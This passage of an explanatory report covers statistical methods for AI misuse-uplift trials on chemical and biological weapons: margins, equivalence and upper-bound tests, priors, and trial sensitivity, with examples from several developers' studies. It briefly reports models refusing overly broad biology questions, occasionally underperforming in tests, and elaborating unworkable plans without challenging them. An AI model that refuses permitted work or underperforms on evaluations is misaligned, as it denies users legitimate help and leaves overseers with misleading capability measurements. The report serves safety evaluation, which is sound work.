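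Anthropic has since described its main thresholds in words. For novel weapons, the test is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The earlier test was whether the model could "significantly help", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls this a clarification and says it believes its earlier arguments would lead to the same conclusions under either wording.

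It is hard to check a judgement against a threshold that has no number. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, while stating that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That wording sounds close to the old test. With a numerical threshold, outsiders could have seen whether the limit had moved, though the judgement could still have been wrong.

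### Asking experts and borrowing from known effects

A threshold stated in words leaves the decision to expert judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises this dependence on experts, noting that the judgements may come from fewer than ten people, only three of them for chemical weapons.

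Experts can also help to set a numerical margin, even when no data exist, because they know which steps are real obstacles. The Amazon framework took some of its cut-offs from discussions with experts, including the rule that a model's instruction counts as expert-level if at least 10% of sampled conversations earn that rating, but another panel might choose 5% or 20%. It helps to ask each expert separately, before the trial, how many extra successes per 100 novices would change their advice on safeguards, and to publish the range of answers. This differs from asking what gain they expect. The forecasters who predicted a gain of 15 points in the laboratory trial were not saying that a smaller gain would be harmless.

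Drug regulators have a more systematic method. When an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers test whether a new drug is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these non-inferiority trials sets the margin in two steps:

1. Estimate how much better the old drug is than a placebo from past trials, usually taking the cautious end of the confidence interval. If the old drug saves at least 6 patients in 100, this first figure is 6 points.
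2. Decide how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. If it must keep half, the margin is 3 points.

An uplift trial could replace the old drug's benefit with the effect of a familiar kind of help. Suppose an earlier trial showed that a human tutor raises novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. If researchers decided that AI should provide less than a quarter of a tutor's help, the margin would be 5 percentage points. This method starts from evidence and makes the value judgement explicit. But hardly anyone has measured how much a tutor helps with the relevant laboratory work, whereas there are many past drug trials to draw on. Researchers would also still need a threat model, or some other reason, to justify choosing a quarter.

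Using an earlier AI model as the reference point is risky, even if that model seems to have caused no harm, because small increases can add up across releases. If each new model is allowed to add up to 5 points over the last, ten releases could add 50 points without any of them exceeding the margin. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 avoid this by measuring success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

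### Weighing missed dangers against false alarms

Researchers must choose how strong the evidence should be separately from the margin. In a test for uplift, α is the probability of a false alarm, which means finding uplift when there is none, and β is the probability of missing an uplift as large as the margin. The usual conventions allow a 5% chance of a false alarm but a 20% chance of missing an uplift that large, which gives a power (1 − β) of 80%.

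*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues for reversing the usual priorities, because missing a model that helps somebody cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends 95% power, which lowers β to 5%, the same as α. To detect an overall effect of half a standard deviation, a trial would then need about 208 people instead of 126. If researchers also accepted an α of 20%, they would need only about 137.

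The best balance depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose uplift is equally likely to be zero or at the margin, and the margin is 2.8 standard errors, as in a trial with 80% power. The expected harm from errors is ½ × α × (harm from a false alarm) + ½ × β × (harm from a missed danger). It is lowest when researchers raise the alarm for estimates above 1.4 + ln(R)/2.8 standard errors, where R is the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed danger.

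| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Raise the alarm above | α (upward only) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.97 standard errors | 2% | 20% |
| The same | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| Ten times | 0.58 | 28% | 1% |

The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is almost the same as the one in the top row. Under these assumptions, it makes sense only if a false alarm is about five times as bad as a missed danger, which few people would believe about biological weapons.

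The choice of error rates also depends on how likely large uplift was before the trial. If there were only a 10% chance that uplift was as large as the margin, and missing a danger were ten times as bad as a false alarm, that would justify an α of about 9% and a β of about 8%, not the figures in the bottom row. An upper-bound test starts by assuming that uplift is at least as large as the margin, so the two errors switch roles and α limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model.

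Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing safety when it released Opus 4. It later explained in a post that it had added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background, not because it had shown such uplift.

### The case against very small margins

A smaller margin makes a trial less likely to miss a danger, but the number of people the trial needs grows with the inverse square of the margin. In the invented threat model, experts whose attacks would kill 10,000 people had a margin of 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42.5% with 80% power takes about 6,000 experts in each arm. Nobody could recruit that many, so every model would fail, including a harmless one, and developers would have little reason to run the trial.

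Failing a harmless model hinders medical research, because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines and treatments. Anthropic restricted access to some biology research capabilities in Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Fable 5, an earlier release, to hand the user over to a weaker model. A margin that no model can pass would make such restrictions permanent.

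These drawbacks are a reason to attach different responses to different margins. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels below the main threshold, fixed in advance so that developers have less room for motivated reasoning once they see the results. A developer might increase monitoring if it cannot rule out a gain of 5 points among novices, and withhold the model from general release if it cannot rule out a gain of 15 points. A false alarm at the lower level would then do little harm, so the developer could set that level cautiously.

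## How to test that uplift is below the margin

An ordinary significance test assumes that uplift is zero, so a trial can find "no uplift" simply because it was too small to contradict that assumption. Once researchers have fixed a margin, they can instead assume that uplift is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data contradict it. A trial that is too small then can't show that uplift is below the margin, which gives people who hope for a reassuring result a reason to recruit more participants.

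### Two one-sided tests

The method comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does, so both a large shortfall and a large excess count against it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests:

1. Fix a margin, Δ, on each side of zero before seeing the data.
2. Assume that the true difference is −Δ or lower. Reject this if (estimate + Δ) divided by the standard error is above 1.645.
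3. Assume that the true difference is +Δ or higher. Reject this if (Δ − estimate) divided by the standard error is above 1.645.
4. Conclude that the difference lies inside the margin only if both tests succeed.

The cut-off is 1.645 because each test is one-sided with an α of 5%, though small samples need a slightly higher value. Using two tests doesn't require a correction. The true difference cannot be at both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly passing both tests is at most 5%.

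In the invented trial, the estimate for the 50 novices was 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7. With a margin of 15 points, the test against the lower margin succeeds easily (23/5.7 = 4.0), but the test against the upper margin fails (7/5.7 = 1.2, p = 0.11), so the trial does not show equivalence.

A confidence interval gives the same answer as the pair of tests, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out. Each test leaves 5% in one tail, so both succeed exactly when the 90% interval, not the 95% interval, lies inside the margins. The novices' 90% interval runs from −1 to 17 points, which extends past the 15-point margin. The same rule applies to generic drugs, where the 90% interval for the ratio between the two products has to fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

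*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a worked example from psychology. An experiment had found that people judged others more harshly after seeing organic food. In a later replication, 89 people who saw organic food averaged 5.22 on a 7-point scale of moral judgement, and 95 controls averaged 5.25. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replication therefore showed that any effect was smaller than 0.384 points, which a non-significant difference alone would not have shown.

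### Why high power and a null result are not enough

Before this procedure became standard, drug companies often argued for equivalence by reporting that the difference was not significant and that the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. Many people would accept a similar report from an uplift trial as a careful null result.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the power approach can give absurd answers. Suppose the margin is 20 units, and two studies with 12 volunteers each find a difference of 10 units between two drug products. The standard error is 6 in one study and 2 in the other. Under the power approach, the products count as equivalent in the noisy study, where the difference is not statistically significant, but not in the precise one, where it is. The two one-sided tests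 give the opposite results, because the 90% interval extends to about 21 units in the noisy study, which is past the margin, but only to about 14 in the precise one.

The old method's maximum error rate also rises with study size. Schuirmann calculated that the chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference is at the margin can reach 6% in studies of that size and nearly 10% in studies about three to four times as large, and approaches 20% as studies grow further.

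### The upper-bound test and its four outcomes

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing for equivalence, with one test against the lower margin and one against the upper. If an AI system confuses novices and lowers their success rate by 20 points, they are no more dangerous than before, so researchers can drop the lower test when they only need to support a claim of safety. Lakens describes this one-sided version for cases where only one direction matters.

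We can conclude, at an α of 5%, that uplift is below the margin if the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. That sum is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is also the upper end of the two-sided 90% interval. A reader who has only a 95% interval can approximate this limit by going 84% of the way from the estimate to the interval's upper end.

Together, this test and the usual test against zero have four possible outcomes. The examples use a margin of 15 points and the invented trial's standard errors.

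| Outcome | Example | 95% interval | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift shown, and possibly as large as the margin | The 50 experts, who gained 14 points | 3 to 25 | 23 |
| Uplift shown, but below the margin | Novices gaining 8 points, with 400 people per cell | 5 to 11 | 10 |
| Uplift not shown, and below the margin | 50 novices gaining 2 points | −9 to 13 | 11 |
| Inconclusive | The 50 novices, who gained 8 points | −3 to 19 | 17 |

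A report that gives only the result of the test against zero would label the last two rows "no significant uplift". For a decision about safeguards, the two middle rows belong together, because both show that uplift is too small to matter. Tomek and colleagues also distinguish effects that are real but negligible from effects that the data leave unresolved.

In psychology, Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect that their sample gives them enough power to examine. This advice does not carry over to misuse trials, because the amount of uplift deemed acceptable would then depend on the recruitment budget. With ten people in each arm, the margin would be about 1.3 standard deviations. Lakens notes that such wide margins at least make it obvious how little a small study can exclude.

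### Which margins the novice laboratory trial could pass

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect uplift and set no margin for an upper-bound test. Anyone can still calculate the bounds their result supports, but choosing a margin after seeing the data would not make a fair test.

The main result was four successes among 77 people with LLMs and five among 76 without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The one-sided limit depends on how one calculates it:

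- The simplest formula uses the standard error of the difference, 3.8 points, and gives −1.4 + 1.645 × 3.8 = 4.9 points.
- Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used for their own intervals and which copes better with rare successes, gives 5.4 points.

By either method, the trial rules out uplift of 10 points or more, even at an α of 1%, where Newcombe's upper limit is 8.8 points. A margin of 5 points is borderline. The simple formula narrowly rules out uplift that large (p = 0.047), but Newcombe's method narrowly fails to. Newcombe's method is more trustworthy here because the whole trial had only nine successes.

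The result is also fragile, since one more success in the LLM arm would have raised Newcombe's limit from 5.4 to 7.0 points. The finding that uplift is below the 10-point margin is less fragile and would have held with two more successes, but not with three.

For the ratio of the two success rates, the one-sided limit is about 2.2, so the trial excludes a tripling but not a doubling (p = 0.07). Doubling the estimated rate without LLMs, 6.6%, would add 6.6 points, which is above the limit of 5.4 points, but the true rate may be lower. If it was 4%, doubling it would add only 4 points, which is within that limit.

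### How many people an upper-bound test needs

If uplift is really zero, a trial has an 80% chance of showing that it is below the margin only if the margin is at least 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard errors. The usual two-sided test has the same chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, so a trial can exclude a somewhat smaller uplift than it can reliably detect. The invented trial of 50 novices had an 80% chance of showing that uplift was below 14 points, provided that AI made no difference to them.

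For an outcome that is either success or failure, with a success rate of p in both arms, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided α of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95%. The table uses the laboratory trial's control rate of 6.6% and assumes no true uplift.

| What the trial should show | Power | People per arm |
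|---|---|---|
| Uplift is below 10 points | 80% | 76 |
| Uplift is below 5 points | 80% | 305 |
| Uplift is below 5 points | 95% | 534 |
| Uplift is within 5 points of zero on both sides | 80% | 422 |
| AI less than doubles the success rate | 80% | 364 |

The laboratory trial had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, which was just enough to test a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin would require a trial four times as large. Also testing that AI does not reduce performance by more than the margin would require almost 40% more people and would not help with a decision about misuse.

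Excluding a doubling takes 364 people per arm, while excluding a gain of 6.6 percentage points takes only about 175. The ratio test needs more people because it has to allow for a true control rate below 6.6%, in which case a doubling would be a gain of less than 6.6 points.

All these figures are for a true uplift of zero. If AI really adds 2 points, which counts as harmless under a 5-point margin, the true uplift is only 3 points below the margin instead of 5, and the trial needs about 960 people per arm for the same 80% power. A developer who expects a model to help a little should plan for this larger sample.

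Comparing uplift between groups takes even more participants. Suppose researchers want to show that novices gain at most 5 points more than another group, and that both groups succeed 6.6% of the time. With the same number of people per cell, the difference between two uplifts has twice the variance of a single uplift, so each of the four cells needs 610 people, or about 2,400 in total. Showing that the two uplifts are within 5 points of each other takes about 3,400. If the other group consists of experts who succeed 40% of the time, that total rises to about 8,300, because the experts' results vary more. No published misuse trial is close to this size, so none can have shown that AI helps experts and novices equally to within 5 points.

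### The bound when nobody succeeds

The standard error formula breaks down if nobody in an arm succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero. There is a simple alternative. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that the data leave open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients in which a surgeon had not yet seen a particular complication. *single event*, a statistics note on a University of York website, uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which gives about 3.7/n, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. An upper-bound test at 5% should use 3/n.

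| People with AI, none of whom succeed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rule puts an upper limit on the success rate with AI, and therefore on uplift in percentage points, which cannot exceed that rate. If 59 novices with AI all fail, uplift is below 5 points, even if the trial has no control arm. The rule does not limit the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, because the rate without AI may be far lower. If only the control arm has no successes, the rule does not limit uplift.

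A task that nobody could finish in the time allowed would produce this bound no matter how much the AI helped. Researchers may still be tempted to rely on the bound because it is easy to obtain.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* objects that studies of this kind cannot rely on statistical significance. This is correct for a study as small as that pilot, which had five people in each arm. Even if all five with AI had failed, a true success rate of 45% would have remained possible. But as the table shows, a few dozen participants can be enough to exclude a large effect.

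### The probability that uplift exceeds the margin

Estimating the probability that uplift exceeds the margin requires a Bayesian analysis, like the one Hong and colleagues used to pool their tasks, because an upper-bound test does not give that probability. The estimate depends partly on the prior.

Under the simplest prior, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely in each arm. With this prior and the laboratory trial's data on its main outcome, the probability that LLMs raised the success rate by more than 5 percentage points is about 6%, and the probability that they raised it by more than 10 is well under 1%. The probability that they more than doubled it is about 7%. These figures are close to the p-values of the corresponding upper-bound tests, as usually happens when the prior contributes little information.

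People who had definite expectations before the trial should reach different probabilities that the gain exceeds 5 points. Suppose a forecaster expected a gain of about 15 points, the difference between the median forecasts for the two arms, with a standard deviation of 10. This forecaster would have started with a probability of 84%. Combining that prior with an estimate of −1.4 and a standard error of 3.8 lowers the probability to 11%. For a sceptic who expected no gain, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would fall from 5% to 1%.

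Both have moved a long way in the same direction, but they still disagree about whether the probability is below 5%. If a developer's rule is to release a model when the probability of exceeding the margin is below some limit, the choice of prior can therefore decide whether the model is released. The developer should fix the prior, like the margin, in advance and also show the result under a pessimistic prior. A prior also lets the calculation include qualitative evidence. For example, chat logs full of wrong advice are a reason to think large uplift less plausible, and a critic can then dispute how much less.

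Priors matter most when nobody succeeds. If 77 people all fail, the flat prior puts the expected success rate at 1.3%, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice meant to be neutral, puts it at 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting results, and that using upper 95% limits to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. Here the upper limit is 3.8%. Anyone who entered it into a threat model as the expected rate would overstate the added deaths by a factor of three to six, and multiplying several such limits together would compound the error. The article recommends being candid instead of conservative, by using the available information in the prior and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

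### How far a null result should move belief

A Bayesian can also use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favours one specific claim over another. This ratio is the probability of the data under the first claim divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the odds of the first claim against the second before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it.

We can compare the claim that LLMs made no difference to the novices with the claim that they doubled the success rate. We first assume that the true rate without LLMs was exactly the observed 5 in 76, or 6.6%. The chance of exactly four successes among the 77 novices with LLMs is then 17.6% if LLMs made no difference, and 1.4% if they doubled the rate to 13.2%. The observed result is therefore about 13 times as likely if LLMs made no difference as if they doubled the rate.

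That assumption is too generous, because five successes leave the control rate very uncertain. It is fairer to test each claim with the control rate that best fits all the data. If LLMs make no difference, that rate is 5.9% in both arms. If they double the success rate, it is 3.9% without LLMs and 7.8% with them. Those rates fit the data fairly well, so the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1.

| Rival claim | Odds favouring zero uplift, control rate fixed at 6.6% | Odds favouring zero uplift, control rate estimated |
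|---|---|---|
| A gain of 3 points | 2.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| A gain of 5 points | 5.8 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| A doubling | 13 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| A gain of 10 points | 96 to 1 | 38 to 1 |

Someone who thought zero uplift and a 3-point gain equally likely should still give the 3-point gain a probability of about 29% to 36%. They should almost rule out a 10-point gain, whichever column they use. The columns give very different results for a doubling. The second is the better guide, although it slightly favours the rival claim because it uses the control rate that best fits that claim. A full Bayesian analysis would average over plausible control rates instead.

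Often a reader knows only the trial's power and that its result was not significant, but these are enough to estimate roughly how strongly the result favours zero uplift over a given uplift. With the usual significance threshold, a trial gives a null result 95% of the time if the AI makes no difference, and with a probability of 1 minus the power if the AI provides the given uplift. At 80% power, the null result favours zero by 95 to 20, or almost 5 to 1. The invented trial had 42% power to detect a 10-point gain among novices, so its null result favours zero by only 95 to 58, or about 1.6 to 1. In Altman and Bland's example of the treatments for internal bleeding, the power was 5%, so the ratio is 1.

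### What "below threshold" meant in a study of 527 red teams

The largest misuse study so far with a published decision rule is Amazon's, from July 2026. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 non-experts, whom the study calls red teams, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts who did not know which plans involved AI rated them. Each domain had three groups of roughly 45 people:

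- One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.
- One planned only without it.
- One planned only with it.

This allowed two comparisons. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written with the model from the start and all the first-day plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement from the first day to the second within the group that revised its plans.

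The study reports material uplift only for radiological attacks and lists the other three domains as below the threshold. An improvement on a measure counted as material if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. "Below threshold" therefore means only that no measure met all these conditions. The study reports neither confidence intervals nor upper-bound tests, so it did not show that uplift in those three domains was below 10% of the scale.

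How much this matters depends on how widely the ratings varied. Suppose scores on a 100-point measure had a standard deviation of 20. The generative comparison in the biological domain had 49 people in one group and 90 in the other, so the standard error would be about 3.6 points. A measured gain of 9.9 points would count as below the threshold, although its one-sided upper limit would be nearly 16. If the correction covered 25 tests, even a gain of 10.5 points would not be significant.

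Requiring both comparisons to succeed makes uplift even harder to find. If the true gain on a measure were exactly at the threshold, each estimate would fall short at least half the time, however many people took part. An attacker needs only one good way of using a model, but a large generative gain would not count as material if revised plans failed to improve. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. In the chemical domain, the study describes the revisionist gain in operational planning as approaching the threshold.

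There is a reasonable case for a strict rule, because a looser one would raise false alarms across many measures in four domains, and Amazon wanted to be confident that any uplift it reported was real. Amazon also acted on the radiological finding by changing the model and testing it again. But a developer that treats "below threshold" as a finding of safety needs a rule that guards against missed dangers instead.

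The study's reliability criterion has a similar gap. It compares experts' average estimates of success for AI-assisted plans with the record of past attacks, so it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model improved them. For mass casualties from a biological attack, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. The criterion uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, while the higher figure is almost five times the threshold. Technical experts may well be better judges of whether a biological weapon would work, but the result depends on which panel's average is used, and the study gives no interval for either.

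The thresholds are based on few cases. None of the 89 past biological plots in the study's database caused 100 or more casualties, so the study based its 4% threshold on the four that caused ten or more. The rule of three gives a similar upper limit of 3.4%. None of the 42 radiological plots caused 100 or more casualties either, and the study chose 2% because one had caused 50. The rule of three gives a higher upper limit of 7%. Using the rule-of-three limits as thresholds would not change either verdict, since the radiological estimates averaged 21%.

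Amazon's data may well support the stronger claim. With a standard deviation of 20 points and no true uplift, the generative comparison in the biological domain would have had an 88% chance of passing an upper-bound test with a 10-point margin. Many of the ratings probably varied less than that, because the average probabilities were so low. To make the claim, Amazon would need to publish the one-sided upper limit for every measure in both comparisons and show that each is below 10% of the scale.

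A claim that uplift is below the margin on every measure would need no Bonferroni correction. If uplift on even one measure reached the margin, the test for that measure would have at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of all the tests passing would also be at most 5%. Adding measures therefore makes a reassuring result harder to obtain, whereas under OpenAI's Bonferroni correction it made one easier to obtain.

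## What a null result in one group supports in a conclusion about misuse risk

An upper-bound test can show that uplift was below the margin for the people in a trial, with the models and tasks the researchers chose. Safety reports usually need a broader conclusion, such as that a new model would not help anyone carry out an attack. That conclusion holds only if the trial could have shown uplift, if the upper bound is below the margin, and if the result carries over to other groups, later models and real attempts.

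### Could the trial have shown uplift?

Suppose a network fault kept the treatment arm from reaching the AI throughout a trial. The two arms would perform alike, and with enough participants the confidence interval for uplift would be narrow and close to zero. Even though nobody had used AI, the trial would pass an upper-bound test with almost any margin.

Such a trial lacks *trial sensitivity*, the ability to show an effect that exists, which clinical researchers call assay sensitivity. ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000 that the FDA publishes in the United States, explains why trials that aim to show no difference need it. A trial that finds a difference has proved that it could detect one. When a trial finds none, either the treatment made no difference or the trial failed to detect the difference it made, and we can't tell which from the result alone. A power calculation doesn't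 resolve this, because it usually assumes that participants use the treatment as planned.

The guideline lists faults that make an effective drug look ineffective. Several have a counterpart in uplift trials.

| Fault in a drug trial | Counterpart in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Patients do not take the drug properly | Participants use the AI rarely or badly, or the AI refuses to answer |
| Patients take other medicines that mask the drug's effect | Controls use AI, or staff help people who are stuck |
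| Patients would have recovered anyway | Most controls can do the task without AI |
| Patients cannot respond to the drug | Hardly anyone can finish the task in the time allowed, even with good advice |

All of these problems push the measured uplift towards zero. In an ordinary drug trial, they hurt the company running it by making its drug look useless. The FDA guideline warns that researchers have a much weaker incentive to prevent them when the aim is to show that there is no important difference. Those researchers still have a reason to measure outcomes precisely, because noise widens the interval and makes an important difference harder to rule out. A developer who hopes to show that a model gives no important uplift benefits from careful scoring but gains nothing by teaching participants to use the AI well.

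### How faults make a bound easier to pass

Suppose AI raises the success rate of novices who use it by 7 points, from 6.6% to 13.6%, and the margin is 5 points. If 30% of the treatment arm ignore the AI and 10% of the controls secretly use it, the difference between the arms is only 0.7 × 7 − 0.1 × 7 = 4.2 points, which is below the margin.

With 305 people per arm, a well-run trial has a less than 1% chance of wrongly showing that uplift is below the margin. The faults raise that chance to about 10%. With 10,000 people per arm, the faults raise it from practically zero to about 60%, because the larger trial measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

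Dropouts have a similar effect if researchers count them as failures. If a fifth of each arm leaves for reasons unrelated to AI, a gain of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. This partly explains why the novice laboratory trial's full analysis showed a smaller gain in cell culture than its per-protocol analysis. The ratio of the two success rates hardly differed between the analyses (1.25 and 1.28), because dropouts lowered both rates by a similar proportion.

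Some of these faults were minor in that trial. Hong and colleagues found that only 4 of the 76 controls admitted using AI tools for the study, each in at most a quarter of sessions, and excluding them changed no conclusion. It is harder to judge how well the treatment arm used the AI. Participants in that arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Also, 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment.

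Participants' poor use of AI is a flaw in a trial only if real attackers would use it better. A trial of access to AI should include people who neglect it, as long as they are about as common among attackers as among participants. A determined attacker would probably try harder than a student paid by the hour. But the novices' difficulties may also reflect real limits of the technology, since participants in both arms found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

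Refusals raise the same problem. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic found that refusals could lower the model's results in several kinds of test, so it used an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Testing a model with its safeguards is reasonable for measuring how much the public version helps people, but the result is not an upper bound on how much the model could help someone who gets past them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

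That study also contains a null result from an insensitive test. Novices with LLMs did better on seven of its eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which they averaged 0.53 and the controls 0.58. The researchers had given both arms the scientific paper that described the method, so the task no longer tested whether people could find it. They had also left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to help. On two other sets of questions about viruses and other pathogens, LLMs multiplied novices' scores by four or five, so the null result on its own isn't good evidence that AI does not help novices with virology.

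### Positive controls

A positive control is an extra arm that receives help already known to work. The FDA guideline recommends this design for drugs, with some patients getting the new drug, some a placebo and some an established treatment. If the established treatment beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effect, which makes a null result for the new drug credible.

An uplift trial could include a third arm in which people have the internet and a human tutor. If they did much better than people with only the internet, while people with AI did not, poor AI performance would explain the null result better than an impossible task would. If the tutor made no difference either, researchers could not conclude from the null result that the AI adds no misuse risk. Detecting the tutor's effect would take about 45 people per arm if tutoring raised the success rate from 6.6% to 30%.

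If a trial includes a tutored group to check that it can detect uplift, the tutor's help should not be much stronger than the uplift that matters. A tutor who adds 50 points shows that the trial can detect very large effects, but if the smallest uplift that matters is 5 points, the trial could still miss it. A tutored group also can't show whether participants used the AI badly. To learn that, researchers need chat logs or an arm in which participants work with an expert AI user.

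Researchers can also test the AI alone on computer tasks. In the computer-based study, the best model alone scored 0.49 on molecular biology questions, while novices with access to LLMs scored 0.25. The novices therefore did not use much of the available help, and an upper bound based on their scores would understate what a better user could achieve.

Drug researchers sometimes omit a placebo arm because similar trials have reliably detected the established drug's effect. The guideline warns against this for conditions such as depression, in which drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo. Laboratory uplift trials have almost no record of reliably detecting effects. In the novice laboratory trial, people with LLMs succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than people without them, which is some evidence that the trial could detect some kinds of help with that task. This doesn't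 show that it could detect help with assembling DNA, where few people in either arm succeeded.

In the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, four of the five controls completed the first day's work, and experts helped people in either group who got stuck (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The researchers concluded that the task separated the groups poorly and recommended one that very few people, or none, can do without AI. The task must also be feasible for someone with good help.

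### Does the bound exclude the margin?

A sensitive trial can still be too small. Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists access to Claude Mythos Preview and asked each to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. The company would have considered a single plan notable if graders found it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan was both highly improved and likely to succeed.

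If none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. If one biologist in ten could write such a plan with the model, 35% of trials of this size would record no successes. The trial could not exclude even the 25-point margin, the more lenient of the margins for experts in the invented threat model.

The graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and cases in which the model had elaborated on an unworkable idea instead of challenging it. These findings, which the count does not capture, are a reason to think the true rate is well below 26%, but a report should present them as judgements about the quality of the plans.

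### Does the result carry over to other groups?

Published trials of novices and experts seem to invite a comparison.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice laboratory trial | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 6.6% completed all three | 5.2% |
| Computer-based study | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% |
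| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | One laboratory task in three days | 1 of 5 succeeded at first attempt | 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 21 people with PhD-level expertise | Written protocol | Score of 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 PhD-level biologists | Written protocol | 0.37 or 0.27 | 0.64 |

The computer-based study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose only about 3.5-fold. For Mythos Preview, published readings of the chart in Anthropic's system card differ. One gives an average of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, while *Section 2*, the online summary, puts the lowest control average at 0.27. The chart also includes controls from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which may explain the difference. The two readings imply ratios of 1.7 and 2.4, which fall on either side of the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5.

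Comparing a novice trial with the Opus 4.5 trial doesn't estimate the interaction between AI access and expertise. Using the novice laboratory trial would suggest that experts gain far more from AI than novices, because novices' success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, while experts' scores were 1.97 times as high with AI. Using the computer-based study would suggest the opposite. The results of the two larger novice trials differ from each other by more than either differs from those of the Opus 4.5 trial, and expertise can't explain that difference because both trials tested novices.

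A difference between the results of two trials reflects expertise and everything else that differs between them, including the task, the model, the time allowed and the scoring. Scoring alone can turn uplift into a null result. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the controls, but nobody in either group wrote a complete one. Anthropic would have found no difference if it had counted only complete protocols. The novice laboratory trial used this kind of scoring for its main outcome, which counted only people who completed all three tasks.

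The Los Alamos pilot is too small to contradict any of the others. The difference at the first attempt was 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −16 to 73. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five controls had also succeeded, but its description of who succeeded accounts for only two.

Comparing novices who have AI with experts who don't does not test for an interaction, which is a difference in how much AI helps each group. In the computer-based study, novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of four sets of questions. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on at least some of the same sets. No experts had LLMs, so the study can't show how much experts would have gained from them.

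### Expert trials in which everyone had AI

Anthropic's later tests make the comparison even harder. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert AI user to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

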